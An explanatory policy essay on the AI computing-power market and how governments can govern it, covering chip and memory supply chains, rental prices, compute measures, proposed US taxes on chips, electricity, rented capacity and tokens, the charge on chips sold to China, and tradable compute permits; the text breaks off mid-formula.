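# Governing the Market for AI Computing Power: Incentives, Rules and Procedural Checks

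## What AI compute is, how it is sold, and why it can be governed

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems and to run the finished systems for users (inference). Most of it comes from AI accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. A handful of companies design these chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and most AI developers rent them. Governments that want to influence AI have therefore subsidised the chips, restricted their export and attached legal duties to their use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for governing AI through compute. Data and algorithms, the other two technical inputs to AI, can be copied at almost no cost once downloaded, whereas a chip that is busy with one user's work is unavailable to others.

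### Counting compute

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Running it consists mostly of multiplying those weights by incoming data and adding up the results. These calculations are simple but numerous, and most do not depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands at once. An ordinary processor handles a wide variety of instructions one after another, while an accelerator gives up much of that flexibility to fill its surface with units that multiply and add.

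A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures its speed.

Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At full speed, one H100 would perform about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Real training runs fall well short of peak speed because the arithmetic units are idle some of the time while data reaches them. If we assume 40% of peak, which is ordinary, training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take a single H100 about 8,000 years and 100,000 of them about 29 days.

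US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is there because manufacturers can quote speeds in several number formats. Shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to multiply, so a chip looks faster in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. For the H100 the 16-bit figure gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 again gives about 15,800. (Nvidia's data sheets also list speeds twice as high as these, which apply only when half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. The export rule ignores them.)

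TPP describes a chip regardless of how its owner uses it, while a total in FLOP describes a training run regardless of which chips the developer used. The choice of unit therefore determines whether a law regulates chips or training runs.

Analysts often add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

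### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs chips, and other companies manufacture them. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the total. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so about three quarters of its revenue remained after the direct cost of its products.

Nvidia leads the market for AI chips but has rivals. It supplied 65.5% of the computing power that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google supplied about 22%, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei shared the rest. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies the chips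 to Google, had $16.7 billion in AI semiconductor revenue in the quarter to the end of July, more than triple the year before, according to TIKR's *Google, Anthropic and OpenAI Just Locked In Broadcom's Q3 Earnings Through 2028* (2026).

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures almost all of these designs. It had a record 72.5% of the market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The same ranking, in 金融界's *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高* (2026), put TSMC's revenue at about $40.2 billion. Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, each on a little over $3 billion. Those shares cover every sort of contract-made chip, including cheap ones for household goods, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI accelerators.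 TSMC's revenue rose to $46.7 billion in the third quarter, and 68% of it came from high-performance computing, the category that includes accelerators, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Three companies share this market. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gave their estimated second-quarter revenue shares as 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung may already have taken the lead. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported that the investment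 bank Bernstein had used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Ordinary server memory is in demand too. SK hynix's revenue from all products passed $75 billion in that quarter with an operating margin of 80%, which is unusually high for a business that used to swing between shortage and glut. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand*, attributed the change to long-term agreements with 14 major customers.

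Packaging joins processor and memory on a common base, and the largest packages are hard to make. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in October 2026 that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and that he believed no other company could (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim fits the pattern in the rest of the supply chain.

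The finished chips go into data centres. The five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year earlier. Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, calculated that Nvidia's sales to such customers equalled 26.8 cents for every dollar of this spending, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. The rest pays for buildings, power equipment, networking, memory and chips of other designs.

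Ownership at this end is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The OECD found that each level of the chain has few suppliers and that companies increasingly operate at several levels. Google is the clearest example, since it designs chips, owns data centres, rents out computing time and sells the output of its own models.

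### Chips, chip-hours and tokens

Buyers can pay for compute in three forms, and a regulatory measure that applies to one may not cover the others.

The most direct way to buy compute is to buy the chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, used a price of about $25,000 for an H100, which draws 700 watts. MEXC's *The AI Chip War Heats Up* (2026) gives rough prices of $40,000 to $50,000 for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and $10,500 to $15,000 for Google's TPUs. The buyers are mostly large. Of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, and $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Spending by the second group had nearly tripled in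 a year.

Most developers instead buy chip-hours, which let them use an accelerator in someone else's data centre at an hourly price. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's commitments for compute in 2026 at roughly $50 billion. There is no separate official count of the chip-hour market, but *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of all spending on cloud infrastructure, AI and otherwise, in the second quarter of 2026.

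Developers also sell model output. They charge business customers for each million tokens that a model reads or writes, a token being a fragment of text, often part of a word. The buyers are software companies, other businesses and, through monthly subscriptions, the general public. They may never learn which chip was used or in which country. Sastry and colleagues observe that the price per token is meant to cover the compute used for inference. In a hypothetical example, an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, so the compute for a million tokens costs about 76 cents. If better software doubles the speed, that cost falls to 38 cents with no change in the rent.

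That gap between rents and output has grown. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6 times. Each unit of raw computing power therefore yielded about 1.8 times as much output as a year earlier. Rents could have risen by three quarters without much changing the compute cost of a token.

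The goods are also getting harder to tell apart. In the third quarter of 2026, the market researcher Synergy Research Group ranked Anthropic and SpaceX among the ten largest sellers of cloud infrastructure services for the first time (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Anthropic rents most of its compute from companies ranked above it.

An old chip normally gets cheaper to rent when a faster one arrives, but in 2026 rents for older AI chips rose. They had fallen earlier, as when Amazon cut the rental price of its Nvidia machines by up to 45% in June 2025. By June 2026, the price of a one-year contract for an H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to a research note quoted in 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026). According to the same note, on-demand capacity was sold out and the wait for an order of 1,000 chips was 12 to 15 months. In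 early September the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up 22% in a month, while the newer B200 rented for $6.75. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributed the rise to companies that turned to old chips because they could not get enough of the latest ones. Nebius, a compute provider, then raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

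Compute has no single price. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of actual deals at $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At the lower rate, an H100 rented out continuously earns back its $25,000 purchase price in a little over a year, not counting the cost of the server, the building or the electricity.

The shortage extends up the supply chain. Wei said in October that demand still far exceeded supply and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC built new plants. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion within a quarter, and rising costs led the company to revise its pricing, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

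### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute can be governed because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. The industry has grown several times over since they wrote in early 2024, so this section reviews the four properties with newer figures.

**Detectability.** Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. The 100,000 H100s in the training example above draw 70 megawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much as its chips, which brings the total to about 140 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. By January 2026 the world's AI chips together needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's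 *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

A data centre is much easier to detect than the work done inside it. A satellite image cannot show whether the building is being used to train a model or run a video service. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. They also warn that detection would get harder if developers learned to spread one training run over many smaller sites. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model at a scale too small for a power grid operator to notice.

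AI chips are **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Keeping chips from a whole country is harder. Researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Epoch AI cites this estimate, but its 5% figure for China excludes smuggled chips and the computing time that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper specifications. Exclusion is therefore incomplete, but Epoch AI judges that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that would significantly close the gap with the American hyperscalers.

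**Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up their speeds. Sastry and colleagues call compute easy to measure, report and verify, which is fair for an inspector inside the building but too optimistic for anyone outside it. Chip companies do not consistently publish unit sales, and the top of the range in most of Epoch AI's estimates is about double the bottom. Li's finding about inference raises a more serious problem. If output per nominal operation can nearly double in a year, a limit in FLOP/s or TPP gets looser every year without being amended. A regulator can still measure compute well, but compute has become a worse measure of what people can do with it.

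**Few producers.** Whether production is still concentrated depends on the stage. Chip design is becoming less concentrated. *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that, in two days of October, OpenAI announced plans to buy Google's chips and Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer them. A rule that named only Nvidia would therefore cover less of the market each year. But Google's TPUs, like Nvidia's chips, are made in TSMC's factories and need memory from the same three companies. The bottleneck has shifted upstream to Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which favours governments with influence there. Most countries have no such influence, so the small number of producers was never much use to them.

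### Three kinds of instrument

Governments can act on this market in three ways, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a company plans to build a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, worth $2.5 billion in total, and rent out the chips by the hour.

A **market-shaping instrument** changes the price, supply or ownership of compute but lets buyers and sellers decide how to use it. A 2% tax on accelerators would add $50 million to the cost of the site. The company might build the site anyway, make it smaller or move it to another country. A subsidy, or a public order for some of the chip-hours, would encourage the company to build.

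A **substantive rule** fixes what may be done, by whom or how much, regardless of what anyone is willing to pay. For example, the government could forbid the company from installing more than 50,000 accelerators without a licence, or from renting any of them to blacklisted customers.

A **procedural control** requires certain steps without fixing the outcome. The company might have to establish the identity and ownership of any customer renting more than 1,000 chips, keep the records for five years and report very large training runs. It could then accept every customer it had checked. Procedural controls can also bind the state. A law might require the ministry to give written reasons before shutting the site down, and allow the company to appeal to a court.

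In extreme cases, incentives, rules and procedural checks differ only in degree. A 500% tax on accelerators would stop the project as surely as a ban, and an identity check that took nine months would act as a cap on new customers.

A single law can combine different kinds of measure. A data centre licence would combine a ban on building without permission, an application procedure and very likely a fee. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, and it also imposes procedural duties once the compute used to train a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess the model's risks.

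## Taxes and fees on chips, data centres and AI output

A tax makes compute more expensive without requiring the government to decide who should get it. US lawmakers proposed many such taxes in 2026. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists options for every level of US government. Ten would fall on data centres, ten on AI companies and their products, two on chips, and the rest on data, automation and wealth in general.

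Some of these taxes are meant to raise money and others to correct a harm. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, charges the parties to a deal for the harm it does to others. Suppose each kilowatt-hour (kWh) that a data centre uses causes its neighbours 1 cent of harm through noise and generator fumes. With a tax of 1 cent per kWh, the operator will run only the jobs worth more than their other costs plus the tax. The right rate equals the harm done by one more unit, regardless of how much money the government needs.

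The aims of raising revenue and slowing AI conflict, because a tax meant for revenue works best when nobody changes their behaviour. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax heavy enough to cut AI use sharply also shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

Whoever sends the money to the government may recover it from someone else. In a competitive market, a standard formula gives the split:

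share borne by buyers = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

A tax that at first comes mostly out of data-centre owners' profits can later be passed on mostly to their customers. The split depends on elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1%. In 2026 the supply of chip-hours could hardly respond to price, because capacity had sold out and new orders took a year or more. With illustrative elasticities of 0.1 for supply and 0.9 for demand, renters would bear 10% of a tax and owners 90%. Over several years, owners can respond to a tax by choosing not to build. If that raised the supply elasticity to 3.6, renters would bear 80%.

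### Chips

The importer or buyer pays a chip tax once. A 2% tax on a $25,000 H100 is $500, or about 1.1 cents an hour over five years of continuous use. Once paid, the tax gives the owner no reason to run the chip less, but it does give the owner a reason to keep the chip longer and to put the next one in another country. If the law defined taxable chips by total processing performance, designers would also make chips that fall just below the threshold.

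Who bears the cost of a chip tax depends on how many countries impose it. Because chip factories cannot expand quickly, a worldwide tax would come largely out of the profit margins of Nvidia and its suppliers. If only one country had the tax, Nvidia could sell to buyers elsewhere at the full price, so local buyers would bear most of the tax.

### Electricity

Virginia already taxes the electricity that data centres use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kWh from July 2026 to the end of June 2028. The state kept its sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment and capped the new tax at $600 million a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). According to the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory firm, the tax also covers power that operators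 generate themselves, and the state will refund anything above the cap in proportion to what each operator paid.

The cap corresponds to about 55 billion kWh a year, an average load of 6.2 gigawatts. Above that level the state collects no more tax, and each new data centre slightly lowers the effective rate for the others. The tax then works like a fixed charge shared across the industry, which is a poor way to correct a harm that grows with consumption. Revenue has also been slow to arrive, as Scott (2026) reported in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*.

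US Representative Andrea Salinas introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which proposes a federal tax of 1 cent per kWh. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that the tax would apply to data centres with over 1 megawatt of capacity and that Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year. That implies 176 billion kWh of taxed electricity, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of what all US data centres used in 2023. If the projection is based on that estimate, it is probably too low, because the industry is much larger in 2026.

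A 100-megawatt data centre running at full load all year uses 876 million kWh (100,000 kW × 8,760 hours). It would owe about $8.76 million under Salinas's bill, as Techstrong IT also calculates, and $9.6 million at Virginia's rate before any refund. At 5.2 cents per kWh, almost five times Virginia's rate, it would owe about $45.6 million.

That is a small part of the revenue from the chips. An H100 with its share of the building's other equipment draws about 1.4 kW, so the site could hold about 71,000 H100s. At $2.74 an hour each, they would bring in about $1.7 billion a year. The table compares several possible taxes on this basis.

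| Tax | Cost per H100-hour | Share of $2.74 rent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% of the chip's price, over five years | 1.1 cents | 0.4% |
| 1 cent per kWh | 1.4 cents | 0.5% |
| 5.2 cents per kWh | 7.3 cents | 2.7% |
| 3% of rental revenue | 8.2 cents | 3.0% |

An electricity tax rewards efficient chips and cooling. It also encourages owners to retire old chips sooner, whereas a chip tax encourages them to wait. But it can lead developers to build new sites in a neighbouring state, and it applies to video streaming and bank records as much as to AI unless the law distinguishes between them.

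### Rented capacity

Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to tax data centres. A white paper from the committee's Democratic staff proposed a tax on the gross receipts of operators in the United States, at a rate in the low single digits (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The tax is aimed mainly at the largest AI cloud companies, and most other owners would be exempt for assets built before 2024, according to Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). It would also cover data centres in space. Wyden released draft legislative text on 23 October (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions*, 2026). The package would also end several tax breaks for data centres and use the new revenue to help workers.

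Gross receipts are revenue before any costs, so a low tax rate can take a large share of profit. That share is the tax rate divided by the profit margin. At 4%, a company with a 10% margin loses 40% of its profit, and one with a 2% margin owes twice its profit. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, gives the same range, and *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, by Michel (2026) for the Cato Institute, gives a similar warning. These figures apply to a company that cannot raise its prices, but they show that the tax would hurt a small compute provider with thin margins well before a large, profitable one.

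A receipts tax also favours companies that own their data centres, since a developer using its own chips pays no rent that could be taxed. Wyden's proposal includes a minimum tax on large data-centre users to limit avoidance. Lautz and colleagues object that this rule is complex and could apply to anyone with an elaborate financial arrangement with a data centre.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, introduced in July, would change when companies can deduct their costs, rather than tax their revenue. US law lets a company deduct the full price of equipment in the first year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, the deduction on a $25,000 chip saves $5,250 at once. Spread evenly over five years, it would save $1,050 a year, the same total but later. The bill would withdraw the immediate deduction from data centres that do at least 20% AI work, unless they meet a high environmental standard. Lautz and colleagues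 estimate that this would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036, as companies claim the postponed deductions. Over ten years it would raise $29.9 billion, or $18.2 billion after allowing for slower growth. They put the long-run loss to the economy at under 0.05%, which seems too small to justify the alarm in their title.

### Tokens and other output

The AI company pays a tax on AI output first and can pass the cost on to subscribers and business customers. Large customers can negotiate or run their own models, so small firms that pay list prices would probably bear more of the cost. Users would ask for shorter answers or switch to cheaper models. Some would run freely available models on their own machines, where there is no sale to tax.

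Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August, and the House referred it to two committees. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that a major AI company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates. These rates would apply when unemployment is 5% or less and would increase as unemployment rises above that level. The money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction, childcare and elder care.

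A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million under the 3% option. The 2% option would yield more only if the company's tokens were worth over $15 billion, which might happen if it gave many away or used them internally. For most companies, the "token tax" would therefore be a revenue tax. Revenue is easier to measure than tokens, because developers split text into tokens in different ways. A person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubted that anyone could define a single token. But the 2% option matters mainly when tokens are free or used internally, and those tokens have no market price, so the law would have to assign one. The unemployment trigger is also crude, because the rate would rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

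Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in September, without co-sponsors. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the bill would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use (measured by the data generated), and the "excess profits" of AI firms. A fund for workers would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time.

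The tax columnist Leahey (2026) noticed that the bill's tax on use applies to "computational processing" but defines one unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Kilobytes measure the size of a file, which has little to do with the computation needed to produce it. Ten kilobytes of English text is roughly 2,500 tokens. A model with 800 billion weights, all in use, needs about 100 times as many operations to write them as a model with 8 billion, yet the tax would be the same. A one-megabyte picture would count as 100 units, or 50 if the company compressed the file to half its size.

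Any of these federal bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The charge on chips sold to China

The federal government already takes a share of some chip sales. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. Nvidia told investors later that month that no published regulation yet required the payment. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China if the government received 25%.

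The Constitution is an obstacle to such deals because it provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court enforces this strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge on exports because the charge was based on the cargo's value, which was a poor measure of the exporter's use of the harbour. The government can charge exporters for a service, but the fee must roughly match the service. A fee set as a percentage of revenue looks unlikely to pass this test, since a licence for an expensive chip costs no more to process than one for a cheap chip. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids fees for handling licence applications.

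Defenders of the 15% deal could argue that the companies paid voluntarily, and that a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China was never "exported from any State".

In January 2026 the administration turned the charge into an import tariff. It placed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Chips for US data centres and several other domestic uses were exempt. The accompanying licensing rule required chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, so a Taiwanese-made H200 valued at $30,000 would incur a $7,500 tariff on arrival before going on to China.

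This is a stronger legal position because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and the duty is due before any export. The counter-argument is that the government requires the chips to pass through the country and exempts most of those that stay, so the tariff works as an export tax. The companies best placed to sue also want the licences, so they may prefer to pay.

The charge makes little sense as a corrective tax. If an H200 in China endangers American security, a payment to the Treasury reduces the danger only by discouraging some sales. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

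### For and against taxing compute

Much of the case for these taxes is based on how the United States raises money now. About three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, so the government would lose revenue if AI replaced workers. Ramzanali adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Bill Gates has said that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Compute is also easier to find and measure than most of what AI companies own.

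Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The Future of Tax Policy*, published by Brookings, would tax AI services when consumers buy them, and would not tax chips or data centres. (Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.) They rely on a standard result in public finance that if a government can tax final goods freely, it should avoid taxing what businesses use to produce them. A tax on compute would raise costs for a hospital that uses AI to read scans or a factory that uses it to plan deliveries, which would push up other prices. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. They accept that governments may, in the longer term, want to tax the resources that very advanced AI systems accumulate.

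Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* takes up the steel comparison and argues that computing is not a vice like smoking. It also objects to rewriting the tax code for mass job losses that may never come. Casar's unemployment trigger partly addresses that second objection, since the higher rates would apply only if unemployment rose.

In a personal blog post, *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong*, djarid (2026) accepts Brookings's diagnosis but objects to moving the tax burden from labour to consumption while protecting AI capital. Ramzanali's evidence supports a better reply. The steel argument works best when the tax system is otherwise neutral, but the current system already favours data centres, so a modest tax might only cancel a subsidy. That is also a reason to repeal the subsidy first, which is simpler and has support on the right. The Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome,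 quoted by Leddy, would abolish all the subsidies and predicts that companies would build the data centres anyway.

If so, fears that a small tax would drive the industry abroad look exaggerated, because losing a dollar of subsidy costs an investor as much as paying a dollar of tax. Senator Mike Rounds warned in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that a taxed industry "goes elsewhere", perhaps to China, which is a reasonable worry about a heavy tax. A tax worth 1% or 3% of rent is unlikely to move much existing work, since customers kept paying through the much larger rent rises of 2026. Companies could more easily move their plans for new sites abroad. A tax on AI services sold to domestic customers would be harder to avoid by relocating, because it could apply wherever the chips were.

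Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, calls the tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual economic standards, but concedes that it may be sensible for someone who simply wants less AI. People who think AI is advancing dangerously fast do want less of it, at least for a while, but the tax rates in these bills would reduce it very little. If output per unit of computing power nearly doubled again in a year, that gain would far outweigh the effect of a 3% tax.

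A higher rate would slow AI more but would still target harms poorly. In a paper summarised on TaxProf Blog, Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen list harms that AI can shift onto others, including environmental pressure on local communities, displaced workers and systemic risks from rapid development at the frontier. Electricity use tracks environmental pressure fairly well. Compute tracks job losses poorly, because the same chip-hour can be used to help a nurse or replace a translator. It tracks deliberate misuse worst of all, since a few thousand tokens could help someone break into a hospital's network while billions of others do no harm. A tax high enough to deter that attacker would first price out nearly everyone else.

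## Tradable permits for compute

Under cap-and-trade, the government fixes the total amount of compute companies can use, and trading between them sets the price. A tax instead fixes the price and lets companies decide how much to use. Cap-and-trade comes from pollution control, and its best-known example is the European Union's Emissions Trading System (ETS), which began in 2005. Cap-and-trade for compute exists only in proposals.

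### How cap-and-trade works

The government caps the total compute that covered companies may use in a year. It then issues permits, also called allowances, that add up to the cap, and either auctions them or gives them away. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two common ways to give them away. Under grandfathering, each company gets permits for a fixed fraction of its past use. Under benchmarking, a company gets permits in proportion to its current output, at a rate based on what efficient companies in its industry achieve. For example, a European steelmaker's free permits depend on how many tonnes of steel it makes and how much carbon the most efficient tenth of producers emit per tonne.

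Companies can then trade permits. Suppose two AI companies use 60 units of compute each, and the government wants to cut the total from 120 to 100, so it gives each company 50 permits. Company A can save a unit for $1 million by improving its software, while Company B loses $4 million in business for each unit it gives up. Without trade, each company would cut 10 units, at a combined cost of $50 million. With trade, B can buy 10 permits from A for $2 million each. A then cuts 20 units and B cuts none, at a combined cost of only $20 million. Both companies are better off, and total use is still 100.

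At the end of the year, each company hands over permits for all the compute it used. A company that is short pays a penalty. The penalty must be well above the permit price, or companies will pay it instead of buying permits. Many schemes also let companies bank unused permits for later years.

Credit programmes are similar but don't cap total emissions. A company that emits less than a baseline earns credits, and one that emits more must buy them. Bornstein and Bedi point out that new companies can keep earning new credits, so total emissions can still rise in a growing economy.

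### Fixing the quantity or the price

If a government knew exactly how much companies valued compute and how much harm it did, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government has to guess. The answer depends on uncertainty about companies' demand, together with how steeply the harm rises as compute use grows. Uncertainty about the harm does not by itself favour either policy, because the actual harm doesn't change how companies respond to a tax or a cap.

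Suppose that companies already using x units of compute are expected to value one more at 20 − x, and that at 10 units, one more does harm worth 10. A tax of 10 and a cap of 10 units would both lead companies to use 10 units. If demand turns out to be stronger, at 24 − x, companies use 14 units under the tax, while under the cap they still use 10 and the permit price rises to 14.

If every unit does harm worth 10, then 14 units is the right amount, and the cap loses 8 in forgone value (½ × 4 × 4). But suppose the harm from one more unit rises by 3 with each unit used. The best amount is then 11 units. The cap misses it slightly and loses 2, while the tax overshoots and loses 18. When value and harm both change at a steady rate, Weitzman's general result is:

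advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − h) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error about demand, c is how fast the value of another unit falls as use grows, and h is how fast the harm of another unit rises. In the example, c = 1, and errors of 4 in either direction give σ² = 16. The tax is better by 8 when h = 0 and worse by 16 when h = 3.

Noise and pollution from data centres probably rise fairly steadily with use, which favours a tax. A cap makes more sense if AI becomes much more dangerous beyond some level of capability. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach that level, so it is hard to say where the cap should be set.

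A government can also combine the two. The EU plans to open a second carbon market in 2028, for buildings and road transport. According to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026), ministers agreed to release up to 40 million extra allowances, rather than 20 million, if the price rises above €45 a tonne, which would loosen the cap slightly.

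### Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference

Bornstein and Bedi want AI companies to compete on efficiency, which they think would cut emissions and help small companies and academics. Their scheme covers only inference, because they fear that a cap on all AI development would damage research. It would apply to companies above a certain level of use. Permits would be free, so that companies would not move abroad to avoid paying for them. Each company's allowances follow from a benchmarking formula:

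A = O × B × C

- A is the company's allowances, in units of power such as megawatts. (A workable law would probably count energy instead, in megawatt-hours.)
- O is its output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure by the number of FLOP it uses.
- B is the benchmark, the power per FLOP that the regulator considers efficient.
- C is an assistance factor, normally 1. The regulator could lower it for a company that runs on fossil fuels or broke the rules the year before.

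These allowances cover an amount of compute F = A ÷ E, where E is the power the company actually needs per FLOP. If C is 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough allowances for its whole output. A company that needs 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark gets enough for 1.25 times its output and can sell the surplus.

To predict how companies would respond, Bornstein and Bedi assume that each one maximises this quantity:

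u = −x^(−k) − ax

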